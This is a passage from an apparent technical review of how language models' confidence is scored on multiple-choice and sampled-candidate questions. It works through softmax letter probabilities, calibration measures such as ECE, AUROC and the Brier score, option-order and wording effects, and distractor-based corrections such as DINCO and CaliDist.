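# Option order and wording effects in multiple-choice confidence scores from language models

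## What a model's confidence is and how it is checked

A large language model is a program that continues text. It nearly always answers a question, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Software built around the model can use the score to decide whether to pass the answer on, withhold it or ask a person.

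One common way to measure a model's confidence is to list possible answers as lettered options (A, B, C and so on), ask the model to pick one, and read off the probability it gives to each letter. That probability depends not only on the model's knowledge but also on which answers are listed, how they are worded, and the letter and position each one gets.

### From tokens to letter probabilities

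Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." becomes seven tokens: the common words stay whole, the full stop counts as one, and the rarer "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

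$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Now take a short lettered prompt:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
(A) Sydney
(B) Canberra
(C) Melbourne
(D) Perth
Answer with one letter:
```

With invented logits for the four letters, the calculation runs like this:

| Letter | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
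|---|---|---|---|
| A (Sydney) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| B (Canberra) | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| C (Melbourne) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| D (Perth) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The model's answer is B, and its confidence in Canberra is 0.64. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so a little probability also goes to tokens such as "The" or a line break. Researchers often drop these other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, as in the table. Because the total is fixed, one letter's probability can rise only if the combined probability of the others falls.

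Real letter probabilities are often much more lopsided. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, read the letter probabilities of models from five providers. Many instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, put nearly all the probability on a single letter, though Mistral's models were an exception.

### The trouble with scoring the written answer

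Why bother with letters at all? The model could simply write its answer, and the probability of the written text could serve as the score. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, the sequence likelihood of an answer $y$ with $l$ tokens to a question $x$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

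Each extra token multiplies the score by another number below 1, so long answers score low. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9, a ten-token answer 0.35 and a thirty-token answer 0.04, even though the model was equally sure of every token. Müller and colleagues collected scientific answers that averaged between 286 and 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. One method they tested multiplies the confidences for each token, and its scores fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

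The usual repair is to divide by the length:

$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

In the example above, all three answers now score the same. On real text, dividing by the token count overcorrects. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to confidence against answer length for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Confidence from the raw sequence probability fell as answers grew longer, while confidence from perplexity, a length-normalised measure, rose. The quality of the translations in their data barely changed with length, so the slope there was an artefact. In grade-school maths, however, longer solutions were wrong more often, so a correction that removed all effect of length would discard useful information. Dividing by the token count also makes the score depend on how the tokeniser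 splits words, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out. In its test sentences, "himself" takes two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns take one.

Wording is a problem as well as length, because a model can split its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the total probability for Paris is 0.9, but the most likely wording has only 0.4.

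*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that this splitting can change which answer gets the highest probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because almost nobody writes "U.S. of A.". The paper corrects for the phrase's rarity by dividing the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right when the most probable answer text was picked, 43.8% with length normalisation, and 58.0% with the new ratio. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, the same model did better with length normalisation (77.2%) than with the ratio (53.5%).

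Answer letters avoid both faults because each is one token long and has no paraphrases. Early findings that large models are well calibrated on lettered questions made the format more appealing, and researchers began converting open answers into lists of options to take advantage of that calibration.

### Calibration and ranking

A good confidence score has to do two separate jobs. Its numbers should match frequencies: of all the answers that get 0.8, 80% should be right. This is calibration, and for a score $s$ the condition is

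$$P(\text{right} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The score should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called ranking or discrimination. A score can meet either requirement well and fail the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard measure of calibration. It sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

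$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

For ranking the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than shuffling. The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared distance between the score and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

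$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (s_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, higher for AUROC.

### Ten answers worked through

Here are ten invented answers, eight of them right:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Five bins, each 0.2 wide, cover the confidence range from 0 to 1. The top bin holds five answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.15. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds four answers, all correct, with an average confidence of 0.72, so the gap is 0.28. The answer at 0.30 is the only one in its bin and is wrong, so the gap is 0.30. The other two bins are empty.

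$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.28 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.217$$

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The eight right answers and two wrong ones form 16 pairs. All eight right answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.30, and four have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.91. That makes 12 pairs of 16, so AUROC is 0.75.

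If all ten answers instead had a confidence of 0.8, they would fall in one bin whose average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so ECE would be zero. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the two mistakes, because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer would be tied, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measure | Varied scores | 0.8 for everything |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (five bins) | 0.217 | 0 |
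| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the constant. The Brier score and AUROC both favour the varied scores.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins. For the same ten answers, the ECE of the varied scores is 0.217 with five bins, 0.067 with two and 0.007 with one, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Having only ten answers exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the ECE of one score fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they went from 15 bins to 10. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its bin count. A variant called smooth ECE uses no bins, though *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that it keeps the other main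 drawbacks of ECE.

### Measuring the value of abstention

A system that can decline to answer most needs confidence scores that rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a test of this ranking in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. The evaluator sorts the answers by score, replaces the lowest-scoring share with "Sorry, I don't know", and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share withheld. If the scores rank the answers well, accuracy rises as more answers are withheld.

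Accuracy on the ten answers starts at 80%. Withholding the answer with confidence 0.30 raises it to 89%. Withholding the next four, all of them correct, lowers it back to 80%. Accuracy reaches 100% only when the wrong answer at 0.91 is withheld too, which brings the share of answers withheld to 60%. Removing one confident error can therefore require withholding many correct answers. If the system gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, it has no basis for choosing which to withhold, and accuracy stays at 80% on average however many it withholds.

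Ren and colleagues found that the probability of the written answer did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With Google's PaLM-2 Large, the raw sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.40, so abstaining on low scores would tend to discard right answers before wrong ones. Length normalisation raised the AUROC to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

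### Good calibration can hide poor ranking

Real confidence scores can behave much like the constant 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that got 28% of them right. For one score, the models described their confidence in words, which the researchers mapped to numbers. The other was the rate of agreement among ten sampled answers. The verbal score had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the average accuracy from question to question.

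A standard decomposition of the Brier score makes the difference visible:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration error in squared form. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each confidence group departs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers. The agreement score had twice the resolution of the verbal one (0.064 against 0.032). This more than outweighed its worse calibration, giving it a better (lower) Brier score of 0.147, against 0.171.

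Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this when they trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. The model shifted among a few high confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

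Poor calibration is much easier to fix than a failure to score right answers above wrong ones. A developer can use answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that this kind of rescaling lowered the ECE of four models' verbal confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Their AUROC was only 0.53–0.60, and rescaling cannot improve it if the scores stay in the same order. When a model gives almost every answer the same score, as Müller and colleagues saw with letter probabilities after instruction tuning, the scores barely rank the answers at all.

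A confidence score can also have a high AUROC without separating good answers from bad ones to the same question, which scores for lettered options are supposed to do. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. This score had perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. It was somewhat useful because it separated easy questions from hard ones, but it gave every answer to the same question the same score.

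### The same options in another order

In the earlier Australian capitals example, swapping two lines makes Canberra option A and Sydney option B. The question and the four cities stay the same. If the score depended only on what the model knows about Australia, Canberra would get 0.64 again.

Suppose the model's confidence falls to 0.50 when the options are reordered. A system that answers only above 0.6 would then answer with the options in one order and abstain with them in the other. ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and the abstention curve may not reveal this, because each is normally calculated from one score per answer, using whatever order the tester happened to choose. Across a large dataset, the increases and decreases can cancel out, so the averages can look good even when individual scores change with option order.

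A model's confidence in an answer often changes when the same options are reordered, though it should not. How much does it change, and can a correction make it stable enough to use in deciding when a system should act?

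## Turning an open answer into a choice among candidates

An open question has no options, so someone has to list candidate answers before their order can be changed. The model itself usually generates them. Ren and colleagues at Google worked out this way of converting open questions to multiple choice for general question answering in December 2023, a few months after a group building robot planners had used the same idea.

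### From one question to a lettered list

The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the question four times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls randomness, and at 1.0 the model draws each token with exactly its softmax probability, so the four answers can differ.
2. The software removes duplicates.
3. It puts a letter in front of each remaining answer and asks the model to reply with the letter of the best one.
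4. It reads the probability of each letter as the next token.
5. The candidate with the most probable letter becomes the answer.

Ren and colleagues also tried asking a model for several different answers in a single reply, but those answers were worse than ones sampled one at a time.

In symbols, $x$ is the question, $\{cy\}$ is the list of candidates with their letters, and $c_i$ is the letter of candidate $y_i$. The chosen answer is

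$$\hat{y} = y_r, \quad r = \arg\max_i \; p(c_i \mid x, \{cy\})$$

The same model writes the answers and then judges them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that several open and commercial models were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at producing an answer. Whether the second step helps therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

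### Three ways to score the winner

Deciding when to abstain is harder than choosing among candidates for one question, because it requires comparing answers to different questions. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of score for this.

"Sample and Select" uses the winner's letter probability, in logarithmic form:

$$s = \log p(c_r \mid x, \{cy\})$$

A variant adds "None of the above" to the list. The winner is still the best of the real candidates, but its score is now the probability of the extra option with the sign reversed:

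$$s = -\,p(c_{\text{nota}} \mid x, \{cy\}_{+\text{nota}})$$

"Sample and Eval" does without the contest. The model sees one proposed answer and judges whether it is right:

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y_i)$$

Pointwise scoring, in which the model judges each candidate answer on its own, closely resembles P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. For TruthfulQA, the prompt asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" and offered the replies "A) Yes" and "B) No". The software still reads a letter, but the two options are the same for every answer. Another version shows the model the other candidates before it judges.

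The hybrid uses the list to choose and then throws the letter probability away. It scores the winner pointwise, and subtracts the probability of "None of the above" when the list includes that option:

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat{y}) - p(c_{\text{nota}} \mid x, \{cy\}_{+\text{nota}})$$

If the model assigns 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "None of the above", the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The score can be negative, so it is not a probability and ECE does not apply to it. Ren and colleagues instead measured how well the score ranks answers, using AUROC (which they call calibration-AUC) and the area under the abstention curve. They estimate that self-evaluation adds one or two times the original inference time, with the hybrid at the upper end.

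### Results on TruthfulQA

The main test ran PaLM-2 Large and GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on TruthfulQA. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned as a judge graded the answers, and its grades match human ones 90–95% of the time.

| Score | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2% | 0.398 | 67.2% | 0.405 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.8% | 0.501 | 67.2% | 0.421 |
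| Sample and Select | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 |
| Sample and Select, "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 |
| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 59.0% | 0.688 | 68.5% | 0.514 |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 0.738 | 72.2% | 0.517 |
| Hybrid, "None of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | – | – |

The GPT-3 results have gaps because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Several of those could be variants of one letter, such as "A" with and without a space, so the list could lack a probability for the letter assigned to "None of the above".

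Choosing by letter improved accuracy in both models by about five points over length-normalised likelihood. But the letter probability was nearly useless for deciding when to abstain, with an AUROC of 0.532 for PaLM-2 and below chance for GPT-3.

PaLM-2's AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.726, with accuracy almost unchanged, when the study made two changes. It added "None of the above" to the list of options, and it switched the confidence score from the probability of the winning option's letter to the probability of rejecting the whole list. The study does not separate their effects.

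For PaLM-2, the hybrid with "None of the above", which Ren and colleagues judged best overall, has the highest AUROC, but it leads plain Sample and Eval by only 0.015. Sample and Eval has slightly higher accuracy and a slightly larger area under the abstention curve (0.582 against 0.581), so judging each answer alone works nearly as well as using the list. The list has a clearer advantage with GPT-3, where choosing by letter was more than four points more accurate than choosing by Sample and Eval. But none of GPT-3's scores ranked its answers much better than chance.

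Improving the candidates did not make the letter probability a better confidence score. In a further test, PaLM-2 criticised and rewrote each candidate before the selection step. Accuracy with Sample and Select rose to 64.9%, but its AUROC fell slightly to 0.504. The hybrid with "None of the above" still had an AUROC of 0.727.

### Results on summaries, and a test of option order

Ren and colleagues also tested the same scores with PaLM-2 on 1,000 Reddit posts to summarise from their second dataset, TL;DR. Listing the candidates together again improved selection, with 70.2% of the selected summaries being good, against 65.8% with sequence likelihood. Ranking was poor with every score. Sample and Select had an AUROC of 0.467, and adding "None of the above" raised it only to 0.495. The hybrid reached 0.522, about the same with or without the extra option, which was lower than the 0.532 for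 length-normalised likelihood. The best AUROC, 0.552, came from Sample and Eval with the other candidates shown, a variant that had worsened PaLM-2's results on TruthfulQA.

The labels may be part of the problem. A reward model trained to predict which summaries people prefer was used to label summaries as good or bad, and it agreed with human ratings only 71% of the time. Noisy labels pull any AUROC towards 0.5, but they cannot explain why the elaborate scores did no better than a simple likelihood evaluated against the same labels.

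Ren and colleagues also checked whether option order mattered. They averaged each candidate's score over every possible order, which requires 24 prompts instead of one when there are four candidates.

| Sample and Select, PaLM-2 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one order | 58.3% | 0.532 |
| TruthfulQA, all orders averaged | 58.9% | 0.521 |
| TL;DR, one order | 70.2% | 0.467 |
| TL;DR, all orders averaged | 70.7% | 0.439 |

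Accuracy barely rose and AUROC fell a little, so they kept the single order to save computation. These results are weak evidence that order is harmless. The test covered only the plain letter score, which was already poor at ranking answers, and it compared dataset averages, which can hide changes in individual scores.

### A letter probability is a share

A score can work fairly well for choosing among one question's candidates but fail when compared across questions, because the softmax turns each candidate's score into a share of a total that depends on the other candidates.

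Probability dispersion occurs when equivalent candidates split the probability of a single answer. A letter's probability is its weight, the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of all the letters' weights. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a weight of 6 and Sydney and Melbourne 1 each, Canberra's probability is 6/8, or 0.75. If "The city of Canberra" is added to the list, also with a weight of 6, each version of the right answer gets 6/14, or 0.43. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but a system with a threshold of 0.6 would now abstain.

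The opposite error occurs when every candidate is wrong. If Sydney has a weight of 1 and Melbourne and Perth have 0.05 each, Sydney's share is 1/1.1, or 0.91, because the other candidates are even less plausible.

| Candidates | Weights | Probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| One right, two wrong | 6, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| The right one twice, two wrong | 6, 6, 1, 1 | 0.43 |
| Three wrong | 1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.91 |
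| Three wrong and "None of the above" | 1, 0.05, 0.05, 4 | 0.20 for Sydney |

A wrong answer with a weight of 1 thus gets more than twice the confidence of a right answer with a weight of 6. The raw weights would have ranked them correctly, which is why Ren and colleagues argue for using the logit before the softmax. But their printed formula takes the logarithm of the softmax probability, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A true logit would remove the direct competition between candidates, but each score would still depend somewhat on the other candidates because the model reads the whole list before it produces any logit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, which is their reason for the hybrid.

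### Duplicates and several right answers

Identical answers are easy to remove, but detecting paraphrases requires comparing meanings. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) does this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that labels one sentence as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. The method compares sampled answers in both directions, merges compatible ones, and lists one representative per group plus "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the language model assigns to the letter of its own main answer.

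They tested seven open-weight models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with eight extra samples per question. Listing the raw samples without merging lowered AUROC in every case, by 0.016 to 0.066 on TriviaQA and by 0.055 to 0.111 on Natural Questions. For Qwen2.5-32B the results were:

| Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Merged candidates | 0.940 | 0.850 |
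| Raw samples, duplicates left in | 0.874 | 0.741 |
| One answer judged alone (P(True)) | 0.890 | 0.785 |

In four of the fourteen combinations of model and dataset, using a list full of duplicates was worse than judging one answer alone. In the other ten, it was better.

These results for a letter score are much better than PaLM-2's 0.532 on TruthfulQA. But the questions here are short and factual, while TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions, and the models are also different. Four of the seven had no instruction tuning, which Müller and colleagues found tends to push nearly all the probability onto one letter. The merged list also had a better Brier score than P(True), for instance 0.084 against 0.117 with Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA. In the paper's example, the answer being assessed is option A. If every question is laid out this way, any bias a model has toward A affects every score.

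Merging paraphrases cannot help when a question has several different right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of a model's 20 answers, 6 might be acetaminophen and 12 ibuprofen. Then 18 of the 20 are right, but agreement with acetaminophen is only 0.3.

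To measure the effect they built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers each, and tried 15 existing confidence methods. None of the 15 reads the letters of a list of rivals, but those that rely on how often or how probably the model produces an answer face the same splitting. Their results for Llama 3.1 70B include these averages:

| Llama 3.1 70B | One right answer | Six right answers |
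|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| P(True), other candidates shown | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose by almost 14 points while agreement fell by 15. Agreement fell more for the 70B model (0.154) than for the 8B model (0.056), probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates among them. P(True) changed much less, since it scores one answer at a time, but it was far too high from the start. Showing the other candidates made it steadier and even more overconfident.

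Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled responses to address this problem. The sum is closer to the probability that the model will say something right than to the probability that one particular answer is right. A system that will act on a single answer needs the second probability.

### When the right answer is missing

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the list includes a right one, but if the model does not know the answer, four samples may be four different mistakes. Choosing from a list also prevents the model from coming up with another answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) let six models review their answers for up to five rounds, both as free text and as a choice among fixed options. With fixed options, right choices were stable and the models seldom changed wrong first choices. With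 free text, the models corrected more of their errors in the early rounds but changed some right answers to wrong ones in the later rounds.

Adding "None of the above" lets the model reject the other options. In the arithmetic above, a weight of 4 on that option lowers Sydney's score from 0.91 to 0.20, but a real model may not give it that much weight when it should.

### Adding wrong answers on purpose

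Some researchers deliberately add distractors (plausible wrong answers), hoping to lower a model's confidence. Psychologists have found that considering the opposite has this effect on people. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested the idea on nine models and three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA (hard), FaVIQ (medium) and TriviaQA (easy). Each model first answered freely and stated its confidence. It was then given the right answer shuffled among three distractors written by GPT-4o-mini, and again gave an answer and a stated confidence.

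On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 35% of questions correctly in the open format and 73% when it chose from a list of candidates, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But the list always included the right answer, which made the task much easier. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.5% correctly in the open format. If it had known only those answers and guessed blindly among the four options for the rest, it would have scored 31% with the list. It scored 47%, so it also recognised some answers it could not produce, or ruled out some weak distractors.

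The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in ECE is left after accounting for the easier task. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. A rise in accuracy then lowers ECE by the same amount, with no change in the confidence the model states.

| SimpleQA | Accuracy, open → list | ECE, open → list | Rise in accuracy | Fall in ECE |
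|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% → 55.8% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.6% → 51.7% | 0.680 → 0.253 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The last two columns nearly match. On this estimate, GPT-4-turbo's average confidence was about 0.82 both with and without the options. Llama 3 70B is the main exception, with confidence falling by about nine points. The calculation ignores questions the models declined to answer, but it clearly shows that accuracy rose toward the level of confidence, while confidence mostly stayed the same.

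TriviaQA fits this reading. The models already did well there, so the list had less accuracy to add, and the calibration gains were smaller. For GPT-4o, ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of the 0.083, because GPT-4o got 95.6% of the questions right when it was given the options. The rest must come from answers it was too unsure about, so Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated its confidence cannot fully explain the result.

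Showing a model the options can also lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 57 TriviaQA questions when it saw the list, while it corrected 119 wrong answers.

In practice, nobody can guarantee that the list of candidates includes the right answer, since a system that could would have little need for the model. A fairer test of how distractors affect confidence keeps the answer fixed and changes only its confidence score.

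### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) turns an open answer into a choice among candidates with a method called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence). The model generates alternatives to an answer and judges each in a separate prompt. The confidence is either P(True) or a stated percentage, depending on the version.

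Models are suggestible, in that merely including a claim in the prompt seems to raise a model's confidence in it. The effect seems stronger when the model has little other information. For example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though both cannot be true.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is attributed to the user or to the model itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that some wrong answers got close to 0% confidence when attributed to the user and up to 60% when attributed to the model.

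DINCO treats suggestibility as a factor $\beta$ that inflates every claim on the same subject equally. If $f(c)$ is the measured confidence in claim $c$ and $f^*(c)$ the confidence without inflation, then $f(c) = \beta f^*(c)$. For a set of claims of which exactly one is true, the uninflated values should add up to 1, which gives

$$\beta \approx \sum_c f(c)$$

So the method divides the confidence in the main answer $c_0$ by the total:

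$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

The two weights, both computed with an NLI model, account for duplicates. The first, $w_{\text{unique}}$, shrinks when other rivals entail the same claim, so two copies of one rival each count half. The second, $w_{\text{contra}}$, is the probability that the rival contradicts the main answer. A paraphrase of the main answer therefore gets a weight near zero and barely lowers that answer's confidence.

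The maximum with 1 matters just as much. Here are three invented cases, with distinct rivals that all contradict the answer:

| Confidence in the answer | Confidence in two rivals | Total | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the model assigns low confidence to every candidate, so the score stays low. A plain share would have raised the score to 0.50, the same mistake that gave Sydney 0.91.

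DINCO needs the model to judge each rival answer in a separate prompt. A model that sees all the candidates together can make its confidence scores add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO uses. Across 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence Qwen3-8B gave to ten candidate answers tended to be higher when its main answer was wrong.

The final score is the average of the normalised confidence and the rate of agreement among sampled answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin include the agreement rate because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

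The tests compared DINCO with the agreement method on short factual answers from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and on single claims from biographies that the models had written. DINCO used five rivals and five samples, while the agreement method used ten samples.

| Test and model | P(True): ECE / AUROC | Agreement: ECE / AUROC | DINCO: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
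| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.076 / 0.767 |

Each row gives three scores for the same answers, so none of the gains come from an easier task. That makes these results far more persuasive than the drop in ECE from giving a model the right answer. The calibration gains are large, except that averaging in the agreement rate raised Qwen3-1.7B's ECE from 0.084 to 0.177. Ranking improves over agreement on TriviaQA, improves less on SimpleQA, and does not improve for the biographies. On SimpleQA, the plain probability of the written answer ranked GPT-4.1's answers at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.800, though its ECE was 0.263.

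Agreement among 100 samples took 7.6 times as much compute as DINCO and still performed worse. DINCO takes 32% more compute than agreement among ten samples. Removing the duplicate weights raised the ECE of the normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B from 0.171 to 0.358 and lowered AUROC from 0.853 to 0.778.

Access to token probabilities also matters. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's written percentages and asked it to list rival answers, ECE was still a respectable 0.161, but AUROC fell to 0.605, compared with 0.750 for simple agreement among samples. Agreement would therefore be a better way to decide which answers to withhold when only text is available.

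### Testing an answer with misleading text

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) keeps the options unchanged and adds distractors to the prompt as misleading text, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. A model gets a lower score if this text changes its answer or makes its confidence swing.

The method asks for one or more distracted answers per rival label. It computes $\mu$, the share of these answers that differ from the original, weighted by their confidence, and $\delta$, the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction. These combine into a reliability value, with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

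$$\lambda = \frac{1 - \mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

CaliDist rescales $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10, then uses an S-shaped function to turn it into a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the original confidence. The method can therefore lower a score but never raise it. Jawad and Caragea fitted the function's two parameters on 200 labelled examples per task.

CaliDist lowered the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on seven classification benchmarks from 0.152 to between 0.041 and 0.045, depending on the type of distractor. Some of that gain comes from having labelled examples at all, since temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on such examples, lowered it to 0.074. For Qwen3 8B, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.263 to 0.241, while CaliDist lowered it to between 0.038 and 0.052. CaliDist also improved ranking for that model, raising AUROC on all four benchmarks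 where Jawad and Caragea report it, for example from 0.700 to 0.776 on CommonsenseQA.

Those results are based on token probabilities. With stated confidence, the benefit was smaller for the two open models and close to zero for the commercial ones. GPT-4o-mini's average ECE went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's ECE on HellaSwag did not change.

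## How the wording of the options changes the score

Much of the case for reading a model's confidence from its answer-letter probabilities comes from an early study at the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models' letter probabilities matched their accuracy well, but no longer did when the researchers changed the text of a single option.

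### The early evidence for lettered options

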